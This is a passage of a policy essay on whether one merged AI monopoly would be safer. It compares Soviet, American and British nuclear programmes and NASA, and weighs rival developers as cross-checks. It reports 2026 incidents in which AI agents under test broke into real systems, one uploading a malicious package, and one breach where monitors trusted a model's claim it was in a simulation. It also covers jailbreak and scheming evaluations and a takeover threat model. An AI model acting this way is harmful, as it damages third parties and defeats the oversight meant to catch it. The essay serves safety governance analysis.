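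Even an accurate count would not show that the monopoly was more dangerous. Medvedev also lists 12 American nuclear accidents over the same period, though several happened in research reactors or fuel plants. Soviet secrecy about accidents is a more telling difference. Medvedev writes that the Soviet authorities publicised only two of the ten accidents, and those only in passing. They concealed accidents even from the staff of other nuclear plants. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, Soviet specialists got the details only from an internal bulletin, although people around the world knew about the accident.

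### How much of this was due to monopoly

Mayak is poor evidence about a monopolist that isn't in a hurry. The Soviet weapons programme had no competitor at home, apart from a second weapons laboratory that opened in 1955, but it was racing the United States. The worst dumping into the Techa came when the Soviet Union was furthest behind. This makes Mayak more relevant to a merger of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google than to a worldwide monopoly, because the merged project would also have a rival abroad. The main difference is that the American project would start ahead. Haste explains less of the later dumping, since Mayak was still putting waste into Lake Karachay long after the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal.

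The civil reactors of the 1970s and 1980s are better evidence. The ministry could not lose customers to foreign companies, and no Soviet company was allowed to compete with it. The designers had ten years after the Leningrad accident to build a faster shutdown system, and more than two years after the 1983 tests to deal with the rods. Both periods were far longer than the pause of about five months available to the merged American project in the middle case above, but the designers did not use them to make the reactor safe.

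Steinberg partly blames the lack of competition. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, he says the ministry's "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" led to self-confidence and even arrogance. But he also describes a shortage of money and factories. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so that it could export more of its oil and gas. It could not make enough of the large steel vessels that VVER reactors required, but its factories could easily make parts for the RBMK. Planners compared three types of reactor for Chernobyl and chose the RBMK because the equipment was available, even though it came last on engineering and cost. A competing Soviet manufacturer would have faced the same shortage.

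Production targets also rushed the industry, even though it had no competitor. Medvedev describes a Kremlin meeting two months before the accident, where the construction chief of another nuclear plant said its third reactor could not start before August. Boris Shcherbina, a deputy head of the Soviet government, shouted at him that the deadline was May. The reactor started on 30 December. "We ourselves lie and we teach our subordinates to lie", the construction chief told Medvedev afterwards. The industry's managers had a reason to cut corners because they feared the government more than they would have feared a competitor. The race models assume that a lone developer has little or no such reason.

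Secrecy explains why the operators did not know about the rods, but not why the designers left them unchanged. Targets partly explain this, since replacing the rods would have meant shutting reactors down. But a stricter limit on how many rods operators could withdraw would have required only new instructions and an honest explanation of the danger. The failure to set one looks more like the complacency that critics of monopoly describe. There was no second Soviet reactor industry whose response to such warnings could be compared, so nobody can say how much of the failure was due to monopoly and how much to the political system.

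The investigation of the accident gives a better idea of what monopoly contributed. The power plants belonged to the Ministry of Power, which was outside the monopoly, and by the end of May 1986 its experts had identified the rods and the void effect as causes. But the official explanation was up to a council chaired by Anatoly Aleksandrov, who also directed the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, which shared responsibility for its design. The council paid little attention to the experts' calculations and blamed the staff, although some of the institute's own specialists had also reached the right answer. People inside and outside the monopoly could therefore find the fault, but the organisation responsible had too much say over the official explanation.

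A merged American project would work under elected politicians, courts and a free press, which make a Soviet-scale cover-up much less likely. But it could share some of the conditions that made the Soviet reactors dangerous. A national project would probably classify its most serious accidents, and the officials who set its deadlines might also oversee its safety. Americans also couldn't rely on a foreign rival to expose the project's mistakes. The CIA knew about the Kyshtym explosion from 1959 and kept it secret too.

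## Comparing the Soviet record with other state monopolies

The Soviet nuclear industry was a monopoly, but it was also secretive, short of money and run by officials who punished delay. Other programmes without a domestic competitor can help separate the effects of these conditions. The best comparison is between the American and Soviet navies, which built similar reactors at about the same time while racing each other.

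### Two navies

*Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) estimates that by 1994 Soviet and Russian ships had accumulated about 7,700 reactor-years (one reactor in service for one year), and American ships about 3,600. It examines 61 reported accidents and incidents and discards those with poor evidence. That leaves 16 Soviet accidents that involved the reactor itself, and no American ones.

The Soviet rate was therefore one reactor accident every 480 reactor-years. At that rate, the American fleet would have been expected to have seven or eight accidents, and the chance of having none would be about one in 1,800. By the end of 2024, the American total had passed 7,600 reactor-years, according to Naval Reactors (2025), the office in charge of the programme, and no reactor accident has come to light. That record is still consistent with a true rate as high as one accident every 2,500 reactor-years,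 about a fifth of the Soviet rate.

Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may have been better at avoiding publicity. It could probably have hidden a small leak, but a melted core would have been harder to hide because it leaves sick sailors and a ruined reactor to dispose of. Most of the serious Soviet accidents can be matched to a reactor that the Soviet navy dumped at sea or left in a laid-up submarine. The American record also leaves out the submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, which sank in the 1960s with a total of 228 people aboard. Neither sank because of a reactor accident, though an automatic reactor shutdown probably left *Thresher* without the power to surface.

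Five of the 16 Soviet accidents were runaway chain reactions, all in reactors that crews had shut down for refuelling, repairs or tests. Ølgaard blames human error and a lack of instruments. In nine others, the reactor lost its cooling. Four of those reactors used liquid metal as coolant, and the rest were in first-generation ships. One of those ships was the missile submarine K-19, which lost its coolant in July 1961. Robertson reports in *Radiological Agents Beyond Chernobyl* that welders had damaged a coolant pipe during construction and that the submarine had no backup cooling system. Sailors went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

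The Soviet navy was also much more secretive. It dumped reactors in shallow Arctic waters, and according to the IAEA this became public only in 1992. *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003) reported that in 2003 the journalist Grigory Pasko was still preparing to ask a Moscow court to release records of submarine accidents from 1961 to 1985.

Both navies were monopolies and both were in a race, so neither factor can explain why one had so many more accidents than the other.

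### How Rickover's office worked

Hyman Rickover, an engineer who became an admiral, founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. The agency belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it controls the design, construction, testing and repair of every American naval reactor. Bowman (2000) told the Senate in *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* that its director serves for at least eight years and can go directly to the heads of both departments. An official who wants a submarine sooner therefore can't easily wait for a more accommodating director, and if one department presses the director, the other can resist.

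According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office's most important feature is that it separates technical authority from schedule. Engineers who answer for the technical requirements, and have their own funding, decide which safety requirements apply to a ship and when to waive one. The managers who have to deliver the ship on time and within budget do not make those decisions. NASA's (2003) study of the office adds that a critical decision needs the agreement of every relevant technical manager as well as the programme manager. The office has no separate safety department, because the engineers who design and maintain the reactors are personally responsible for their safety.

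Naval Reactors is independent of the shipyards and the fleet, but it judges the safety of reactors it designs itself, and no outside regulator licenses them. An assessor would have good reason to object to the same arrangement in a plan for an AI project.

Some of its success may come from cautious engineering instead. Rickover tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*, then replaced it with a water-cooled one after about two years. The Soviet navy kept building submarines with liquid-metal reactors into the 1980s.

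The office also depends on access to foreign ports, which it does not control. American nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies, and one bad accident could close many of them to these ships. That gives the Navy a reason to publish yearly measurements of radioactivity, which it has done since the 1960s. Its latest report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026), includes samples of harbour sediment. The Navy takes these measurements itself, but a host country that doubts them can test its own harbour.

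### Hanford and Mayak

Mayak's American counterpart was the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State. The historian Kate Brown writes in *Plutopia* (2013) that each plant released more than 200 million curies of radioactivity over four decades, twice as much as Chernobyl. If she is right, an elected government did no better than the Soviet one at containing radioactivity.

The figure for Mayak is plausible. Two hundred million curies is 7,400 PBq, and the river dumping, Lake Karachay and the 1957 explosion add up to about 5,200 PBq, not counting the plant's other discharges. But most of that stayed in the lake, so "released" is a loose term for it. The comparison with Chernobyl is weaker. Chernobyl released about 140 million curies excluding inert gases and about 380 million including them, so 200 million is about one and a half times the first total but only about half the second.

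A total in curies is also a poor measure of harm. Hanford's early reactors pumped water from the Columbia River through their cores and back into the river, and most of the radioactivity in that water decayed within hours or days. Mayak put long-lived waste into a small river that villagers drank from. Hanford's tanks leaked, but none exploded. Hanford therefore probably did much less damage than a reader would infer from the figure it shares with Mayak.

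Hanford's operators were still careless with other people's health. The plant released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. Most of this escaped in 1945, during the rush to make plutonium for the first bombs. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released about 8,000 more curies in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plutonium plants, and they did not warn anyone living downwind. A large federal study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, although uncertainty about the doses could have hidden one.

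The public learned about these releases in 1986, when the Department of Energy published 19,000 pages of documents. A free press and an elected Congress brought out Hanford's history only three years before the first Soviet documents about Mayak appeared. The same government agency owned Hanford and oversaw its safety, and its successor still had both roles in 2003, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Meeting Summary* (2003) from one of its hearings.

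Naval Reactors was part of that agency too, so its better record must come from something narrower than the political system, such as its rules, staff or technology.

### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium after the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946. Fans cooled the reactors by blowing air through their graphite cores and out of tall chimneys. By 1957 the government also wanted material for a hydrogen bomb, partly to persuade the Americans to cooperate again. To raise output, engineers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans and loaded new kinds of cartridge, which left less margin against overheating.

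Graphite stores energy when neutrons strike it, so the operators had to heat the core periodically to release this energy safely. They had begun to leave longer gaps between these treatments. During the treatment in October 1957, they heated the core a second time because some of it seemed to be cooling too early. Their instruments were not in the hottest places. On 10 October they found fuel glowing red, and about 11 tonnes of uranium caught fire. They put it out the next day by using water and shutting off the air.

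The release could have been much worse without the filters on the reactors' chimneys. At a meeting while the reactors were being designed, the physicist Terence Price asked what would happen if a fuel can burst, and suggested filters. The others there dismissed the idea as too difficult and left it out of the minutes. John Cockcroft, who ran the separate research laboratory at Harwell, insisted on filters. Builders had already started on the chimneys, so the filters had to go at the top, 120 metres up, at great expense, and staff called them "Cockcroft's Folly".

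The filters are usually credited with catching about 95% of the radioactive dust. They caught much less of the iodine, and the government banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Later researchers estimated that the fire caused perhaps 240 cancers.

Cockcroft belonged to the same state monopoly as the people who built the reactors, but he did not answer to them or share their deadline. Price, who ranked lower, raised the same worry without success. The filters also worked without anyone having to predict this particular fire. Price had worried about a burst fuel can, but they were effective against burning uranium too.

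The public heard about the fire almost at once, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret because he feared it would damage the new cooperation with the United States. The report came out in 1988.

### What NASA lacked

NASA ran the only American programme for sending people into space, and after the Cold War it no longer had a serious rival abroad. It lost two Space Shuttles in 113 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, killing all 14 people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the damage when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

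Foam had been falling off and hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. This time engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. They estimated the damage with a model designed for objects 400 times smaller than the piece of foam. Their briefing took 40 minutes, and the managers in charge of the mission heard a three-minute version.

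The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's safety system with Naval Reactors and found that NASA's safety staff had neither the money nor the authority to challenge the Shuttle programme. The programme paid for their work and decided how much of it to buy. One safety manager held posts in the programme and at the space centre, represented headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The programme also controlled its own waivers. NASA listed 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

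NASA had heard this criticism before. The commission that investigated *Challenger* recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Reviewers repeated the warning in 1990 and 1999. Like the Soviet designers, NASA's managers had years to fix a problem they knew about, and they worked in a democracy with a free press.

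NASA also remained under pressure after its race with the Soviet Union ended. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the agency lost its best argument for funding, and the Shuttle's budget fell by 40% in purchasing power over a decade. NASA kept its ambitious plans anyway. Most of the remaining parts of the International Space Station could reach orbit only on a shuttle, so every delayed launch held up the station. This pressure came from having no alternative to the shuttle. A country that relied on a single AI project could put the project's managers under similar pressure, because hospitals, ministries and army units would all be waiting for the same model.

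The board also looked at US Air Force launches. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with no stake in cost or schedule, had to verify each rocket before launch. These launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Differences between the rockets may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that competition is a poor substitute for an independent check.

### The cases side by side

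| Programme | Rival abroad | Independent safety authority | Openness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak | Yes | No | Secret until 1989 | Poisoned river, waste explosion |
| Soviet power reactors | No | In name only | Accidents hidden even from other plants | Chernobyl |
| Soviet naval reactors | Yes | No evidence of one | Many records still secret in 2003 | 16 reactor accidents by 1994 |
| US naval reactors | Yes | Independent of shipyards and fleet, with no outside regulator | Yearly radiation reports, secret designs | No known reactor accident |
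| Hanford | Yes | No | Main releases secret until 1986 | Large releases, no explosion |
| Windscale | Yes | No, but one powerful outsider to the project | Fire public, full report secret until 1988 | Fire, partly contained by filters |
| Space Shuttle | Weak after the Cold War | Dependent on the programme for money | Accidents public, warnings ignored | Two shuttles lost in 113 flights |

Having a rival abroad does not distinguish the monopolies with good outcomes from those with bad ones. Independent authority distinguishes them better, but the table has only one clear success, Naval Reactors, so anything else peculiar to that programme would fit the pattern equally well, including its small reactors, military discipline and steady funding. Rickover's personality is a less likely explanation, because most of the programme's reactor-years came after he left in 1982.

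The cases are also a biased sample. Chernobyl, Windscale and *Columbia* are famous for their accidents, and the board chose Naval Reactors as a model because of its good safety record. France's state electricity company has run dozens of reactors for decades without a comparable disaster, but people arguing about monopoly rarely mention it. A fair test would list every state monopoly over a dangerous technology before looking at their accident records. Five of the seven programmes also grew out of the same arms race, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

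Naval Reactors has operated for more than 75 years without a known reactor accident, so a monopoly does not have to end in disaster. But democracy does not make a monopoly safe, since NASA launched Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings. Seven cases are not enough to work out how likely a new monopoly is to resemble Naval Reactors rather than NASA, or whether competing organisations would have done better.

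A speaker from Naval Reactors told the DNFSB hearing that the programme's lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that research on unusually reliable organisations is of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Such lessons are especially hard to apply to AI. Naval Reactors developed 27 reactor designs in its first 55 years, about one every two years, while AI developers release new models several times a year and understand them much less well.

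### What to look for in a proposed AI monopoly

Anyone assessing the plan to merge Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI work should start by asking who could block a training run or a release. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the *Columbia* board, told the journalist Graham Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The people who set the safety requirements and grant waivers should have their own budget, their own engineers and enough computing power to run their own tests. They should answer to a different official from the one who sets the deadlines, and their head should serve a fixed term longer than a president's. If they had to ask the project for chips, they would be in the same position as NASA's safety team, which depended on the shuttle programme for resources.

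The plan should also say what happens when the evidence is unclear. If managers refuse to let evaluators examine a model's internal records, the release should stop until the evaluators get them, whereas *Columbia*'s flight continued after managers refused engineers' requests for images of possible damage.

Some safeguards should work even if everyone misjudges the model. The AI equivalent of Cockcroft's filters might be hardware limits on what a model can send out of its data centre, or a shutdown mechanism that the model cannot reach. The project should install these before its first large training run, because they will be harder to add once the project is behind schedule.

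The country also needs the project to keep older models running and available to customers, so that withdrawing a dangerous new model is only an inconvenience. If everything depends on the newest model, the project's managers will find reasons to leave it on.

Accident reports need a publication deadline that the AI project cannot change. The American, British and Soviet governments kept important facts about Hanford, Windscale and Mayak secret for about 30 years or more. Some technical details of an AI accident would have to stay secret, but a law could require an outside body to publish, within, say, 90 days, what happened and who had warned of it.

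Finally, the assessor should check how easily the project's owners could remove these protections. SpaceNews reported that Harold Gehman, who chaired the *Columbia* board, worried about what would happen a year or 18 months later, "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed". A director's promise to be careful would offer little protection by then. A budget and a term of office fixed in law would be harder to undo, though Congress could still change them if it feared losing to China.

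## Counting the chances of failure and who would catch an error

A developer with good rules and good intentions can still train a dangerous model. The number of developers affects how often this is likely to happen and who could notice it.

### Drawing from the urn

In the forum debate on Hadshar and Davidson's paper for Forethought, one commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the world should draw as few balls as possible. In the race models, competition is dangerous because it makes developers less careful, but the urn argument applies even if nobody is hurrying, since more projects mean more draws.

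Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, independently of the others. With one project, the risk is 5%. With five, the chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the risk is about 23%. If there are two serious Chinese developers, the merger would leave three projects and a risk of about 14%.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the merged project's chance of disaster could be higher. One careless project with a 14% chance of disaster is about as dangerous as three careful ones with a 5% chance each.

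What counts as a draw is also debatable. A project arguably takes another draw each time it trains a much more capable model, so a merged project that trained three such models would take as many draws as three companies that trained one each. The commenter wants a tightly controlled process that inspects each system before anyone builds the next, and uses the safe ones for alignment research to improve the odds of later draws. Much of the benefit comes from going slowly, so a monopoly that kept up today's pace of releases would get little of it.

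### Counting the targets for theft

The commenter did a similar calculation for theft, using openly made-up numbers. Thieves might have a 50% chance of stealing a model from one national project, but only a 33% chance against each of three companies, because they would have to divide their effort. But they need to succeed only once, so their chance of stealing at least one model from the three companies would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three companies would be as safe as the single project only if the chance at each were about 21%.

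Security also varies between companies, and thieves can look for the weakest. But a single project is a more valuable target, and Forethought's paper adds that attacks might come earlier, when it has had less time to build its defences. A larger organisation also has more of some weak points, such as employees and buildings. If all this raised the thieves' chance of success against the merged project from 50% to 70%, the project would lose its advantage.

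The calculation treats every theft as equally bad, which is doubtful. The merged project would hold the methods of all three companies, so a thief who got in could take more than any one of them has today. The calculation also assumes that the three companies' defences fail independently. If the companies all run the same vulnerable software, the chance of at least one theft is lower than 70%, but a thief who finds the flaw can rob all three.

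### Whether one good project can protect the rest

Davidson replied that one responsible project might save the others. It could discover how to align powerful models and share the method. It could also show by experiment that standard training produces models that seek power, which would give every developer a reason to change course. The commenter gave a shared alignment method a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that a company would share something so valuable with its competitors. Davidson thought some would, and that even a company that kept its method secret could use its aligned AI to gather evidence about whether other systems were safe.

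Davidson would rather have five projects of which two succeed at alignment than one project with a 40% chance of success. The single project has a 60% chance of failing, while the five produce three misaligned systems and two aligned ones. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the five projects are certain to cause one, but they are safe if the aligned systems can always contain the others. Five projects are therefore better than one if the aligned systems have more than a 40% chance of containing the rest.

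The commenter thinks attack is easier than defence because people are easy to kill, an AI could extort the few people it needs to gain control, and engineered pandemics seem easier to start than to stop. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one might not help much. The defences the commenter trusts most, such as controlling who can use advanced computing power, are themselves close to centralisation. Hadshar worries more about a single misaligned system with nothing to oppose it than about several misaligned ones in a world that also has powerful aligned systems.

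Davidson guesses that, for the next few years, one good project does more good than one bad project does harm. This could reverse once superhuman AI can design weapons that would end the world. In a later comment, Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

The answer also depends on correlated failure, which happens when several systems share a flaw. In the table, each project again has a 5% chance of failing.

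| Projects | Risk if one failure is enough | Risk if all must fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Five, with independent failures | 23% | About one in 3 million |
| Five, where 3 points of the 5% come from a flaw they all share | 13% | 3% |
| Five that always fail together | 5% | 5% |

The figure of one in 3 million is not believable, because the leading developers probably share some blind spots. They train similar kinds of model in similar ways and hire each other's staff. Shared blind spots weaken Davidson's argument, because rivals with the same flaw cannot rescue anyone. They also weaken the urn argument, because five projects that share a flaw count as fewer than five separate draws.

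Leaving China aside, merging three independent projects into one reduces the risk only if a dangerous system has more than about a 35% chance of overcoming the safe ones, and nobody has a good estimate of that chance.

### What two rivals found by testing each other

A safe project can protect people from a dangerous one only if somebody discovers the danger. Customers are unlikely to help much. The commenter admitted in the same debate to switching, like many other people, to more capable models that blatantly lied. A model that hides its aims might also behave well in everyday use.

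A competitor has the skill and a reason to look deeper. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to OpenAI (2025), this was the first major exercise of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its own models so they would not interfere with the tests.

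OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, a model had to keep a password secret, and both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In another example, Opus 4 recognised a trick but revealed the password while explaining that it would not give it up. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed the least.

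Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model from either company seemed seriously misaligned, and that o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The companies mostly found weaknesses they already suspected. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, although some of Anthropic's tests covered less familiar situations, such as whistleblowing. The companies tested models that were already public, so they could not have stopped a dangerous one before its release. The scores are also hard to compare because OpenAI knew its own models better, and its testers developed some of the trick prompts against particular models, then reused them on others that may have different weaknesses.

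A rival can also lose its access. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's programming interface at the start of August, after finding that OpenAI engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. OpenAI said the access was for benchmarking and safety. The two companies still published their joint results less than four weeks later, so they could cooperate during a dispute. But an arrangement this informal is a weak basis for public safety.

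### Who noticed the breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. No rival developer is known to have noticed the breach in any of the cases below.

| Breach | Who detected it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | The victim, and then OpenAI |
| Three by Anthropic's Claude models, from April | Anthropic in July, after OpenAI's disclosure |
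| A fourth by a Claude model, January | Anthropic in August, while preparing records for an outside evaluator |
| Agents in a British government test, July | The government testers |
| One by a Meta model | Unclear, but the press reported it first |
| Google's Gemini, May | Unclear, but Google later confirmed it |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The break-in had begun about five days earlier. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

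An internal team at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier, in late May, when it noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should have been isolated. The agents later caused an outage in the software that hosted the board. The leaders who handled that outage in early July did not know about the board or understand how important the agents' messages were. They had the software rebuilt, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. As with the control rods at Chernobyl, some people inside the organisation had the information, but no one stopped in time.

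Hugging Face also had capable AI of its own. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems and was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models. If a single developer kept the best models to itself, the potential victims of its mistakes would have weaker tools for catching them.

Anthropic had missed three breaches for up to three months. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Its staff found all three by 24 July. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. In one case, Claude had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The library automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

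OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic even though OpenAI had never examined Claude, but this does not prove that the United States needs separate developers. Managers of a merged project could have searched all of its test records as soon as one team had an accident, without waiting for a public statement. The benefit depends on whether the people who run the other tests hear about the accident, which a law on incident reporting could also ensure.

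The review missed a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the breaches as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After looking more closely, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A developer can correct its own account of a failure, but it may judge itself too leniently at first.

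Competing developers that buy their safety tests from the same supplier can all fail for the same reason. An error in test environments from one outside company, Irregular, gave Claude access to the internet. Meta confirmed its own model's breach to Fortune (2026) and, CTV News reported, blamed it on a similar error by Irregular. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular also ran the test in which Gemini hacked three companies and was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI.

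### Why the United States kept two bomb laboratories

The United States government has long owned two rival nuclear weapons design laboratories. Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, was the only one until the government opened another at Livermore, California, in 1952. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had pressed for a second laboratory because they thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, had opposed it. Livermore began as a way to speed up weapons development, and its value as a cross-check became more important later.

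Los Alamos found a serious problem in Livermore's work in the 1980s. Livermore had reported promising tests of an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that was meant to destroy missiles in flight. Scientists at Los Alamos pointed out that parts of the detectors could glow by themselves and make the beam look brighter than it was. Later tests with better instruments found a much weaker beam. Los Alamos had the expertise to understand the measurements and a motive to look for mistakes, because the laboratories competed for money.

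In 1995 the government considered something close to a merger. A task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, recommended moving Livermore's weapons design work to Los Alamos over several years, but wanted Livermore to keep reviewing designs until another form of peer review was ready. President Clinton kept both laboratories. The country had stopped nuclear test explosions, so it depended more on experts' judgment, and a separate group of experts could question that judgment.

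The laboratories still review each other's work on the weapons stockpile, but most of their findings are secret. In one public result, from 2006, the laboratories concluded that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least 85 years, much longer than earlier estimates. JASON, a group of independent scientific advisers, reviewed the work and broadly agreed. These examples show that a rival laboratory can correct a mistake or add confidence to a result, but not how often it does either.

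The Soviet Union also had two weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and, from 1955, Chelyabinsk-70. Both belonged to the ministry responsible for Mayak and the Chernobyl reactor. Their rivalry did not make the ministry's waste tanks or power reactors safe, because neither laboratory was responsible for checking them.

The American example suggests that merging AI developers under public ownership need not leave only one group of experts. The University of California managed both laboratories for more than 50 years, and they still competed. But a second AI laboratory would bring back some of the race, because each laboratory would have a reason to hurry as well as to look for the other's mistakes.

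### What could replace a rival

Government institutes can employ capable testers and do not compete for customers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July while it was testing agents' hacking skills. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI's security team responded well, but its own test had caused the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately given internet access to the Claude model involved.

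After a merger, an American institute would have to judge a project that its own government had created and wanted to succeed. Its staff would need a legal right to see unreleased models and to publish bad results. The British institute would be more independent of American officials, but it could test the project's secret models only with their permission.

Independent evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic has given METR access to records from outside the period of its breaches and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides have to agree to extend it. These terms are generous, and preparing for the review had already uncovered the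 fourth breach, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily. If one of several developers refuses access, evaluators can keep their skills current by working with another, and the refusal looks bad by comparison. If a single developer refused, evaluators could study only the American frontier models it had released.

The project could also set up a second internal team to find faults, which would make access and secrecy easier to manage. But that team may share the blind spots of the people it checks. Suppose the project's ordinary staff miss 30 of every 100 serious flaws. An unrelated group with the same skill would catch 21 of those and leave nine. But if 15 of the 30 come from an assumption that everyone in the project shares, the internal team would miss all 15 and about a third of the rest, leaving roughly 20.

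Automated checks can have the same problem. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the breaches and found that those meant to detect sabotage and recklessness would have missed the most worrying breach. The model had stated firmly in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. A project that used closely related models to do the work and to check it could make this kind of mistake repeatedly.

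A second team would therefore need its own methods and models, as well as the separate budget and chain of command that the project's safety staff should have anyway. It would also need the power to stop a test, as OpenAI's experience in May shows. Worried employees might raise the alarm themselves, but the plan should not depend on their courage. The more independent the government made this team, the more it would resemble a second laboratory, and the chips it used could not be used to extend the lead over China.

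## Asking what dissenting staff could do

An engineer who thinks their AI company is about to make a serious mistake can object internally or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses *voice* and *exit* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how declining organisations learn that something is wrong. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google merged their AI work, their engineers could still resign, but they would have fewer American frontier developers to join, and none if the government also barred xAI, Meta and other companies from training frontier models. Having fewer alternatives could make their objections weaker or stronger.

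### How leaving affects protest

A complaint carries more weight when the person making it can leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he was not consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. But the staff weren't protesting about safety, and they defeated the board that was supposed to restrain the company. Being able to leave gives staff more power to get what they want, which may not be caution.

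People who can leave easily also have less reason to stay and argue. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway, which ran badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest if stuck with the railway, switched to trucks. The government covered the railway's losses, so it could do without them. Hirschman called such an organisation a "lazy monopoly", which may welcome some competition because it takes away the most troublesome critics. In a passage that strategy+business' *Exit strategies* quotes, he also observes that those in power in Latin America long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile.

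An AI company can lose its cautious staff if they leave faster than it replaces them. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 researchers are unusually cautious, and 30% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of their colleagues. If one in five replacements is cautious, only about 127 cautious researchers remain after three years. Even if those who left all join a more careful competitor, and the industry has as many cautious researchers as before, the company they left is now more careless. That is dangerous if, as in Polborn's model, the risk depends mostly on the most reckless developer.

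The merger would stop this sorting among the three companies, but people could still leave for universities or safety organisations. A lazy monopolist might be glad to see them go, since their leaving would no longer strengthen a competitor.

Leaving also protects an AI researcher less than it protects a railway customer, who can escape bad service by shipping goods by truck instead. Someone who quits an AI company is still exposed to any disaster it causes. Hirschman saw this problem in American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. The worse the policy became, the more easily they could tell themselves that the country needed them in government. An engineer at the country's only AI project could use the same reasoning to stay indefinitely.

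### What a single employer can do

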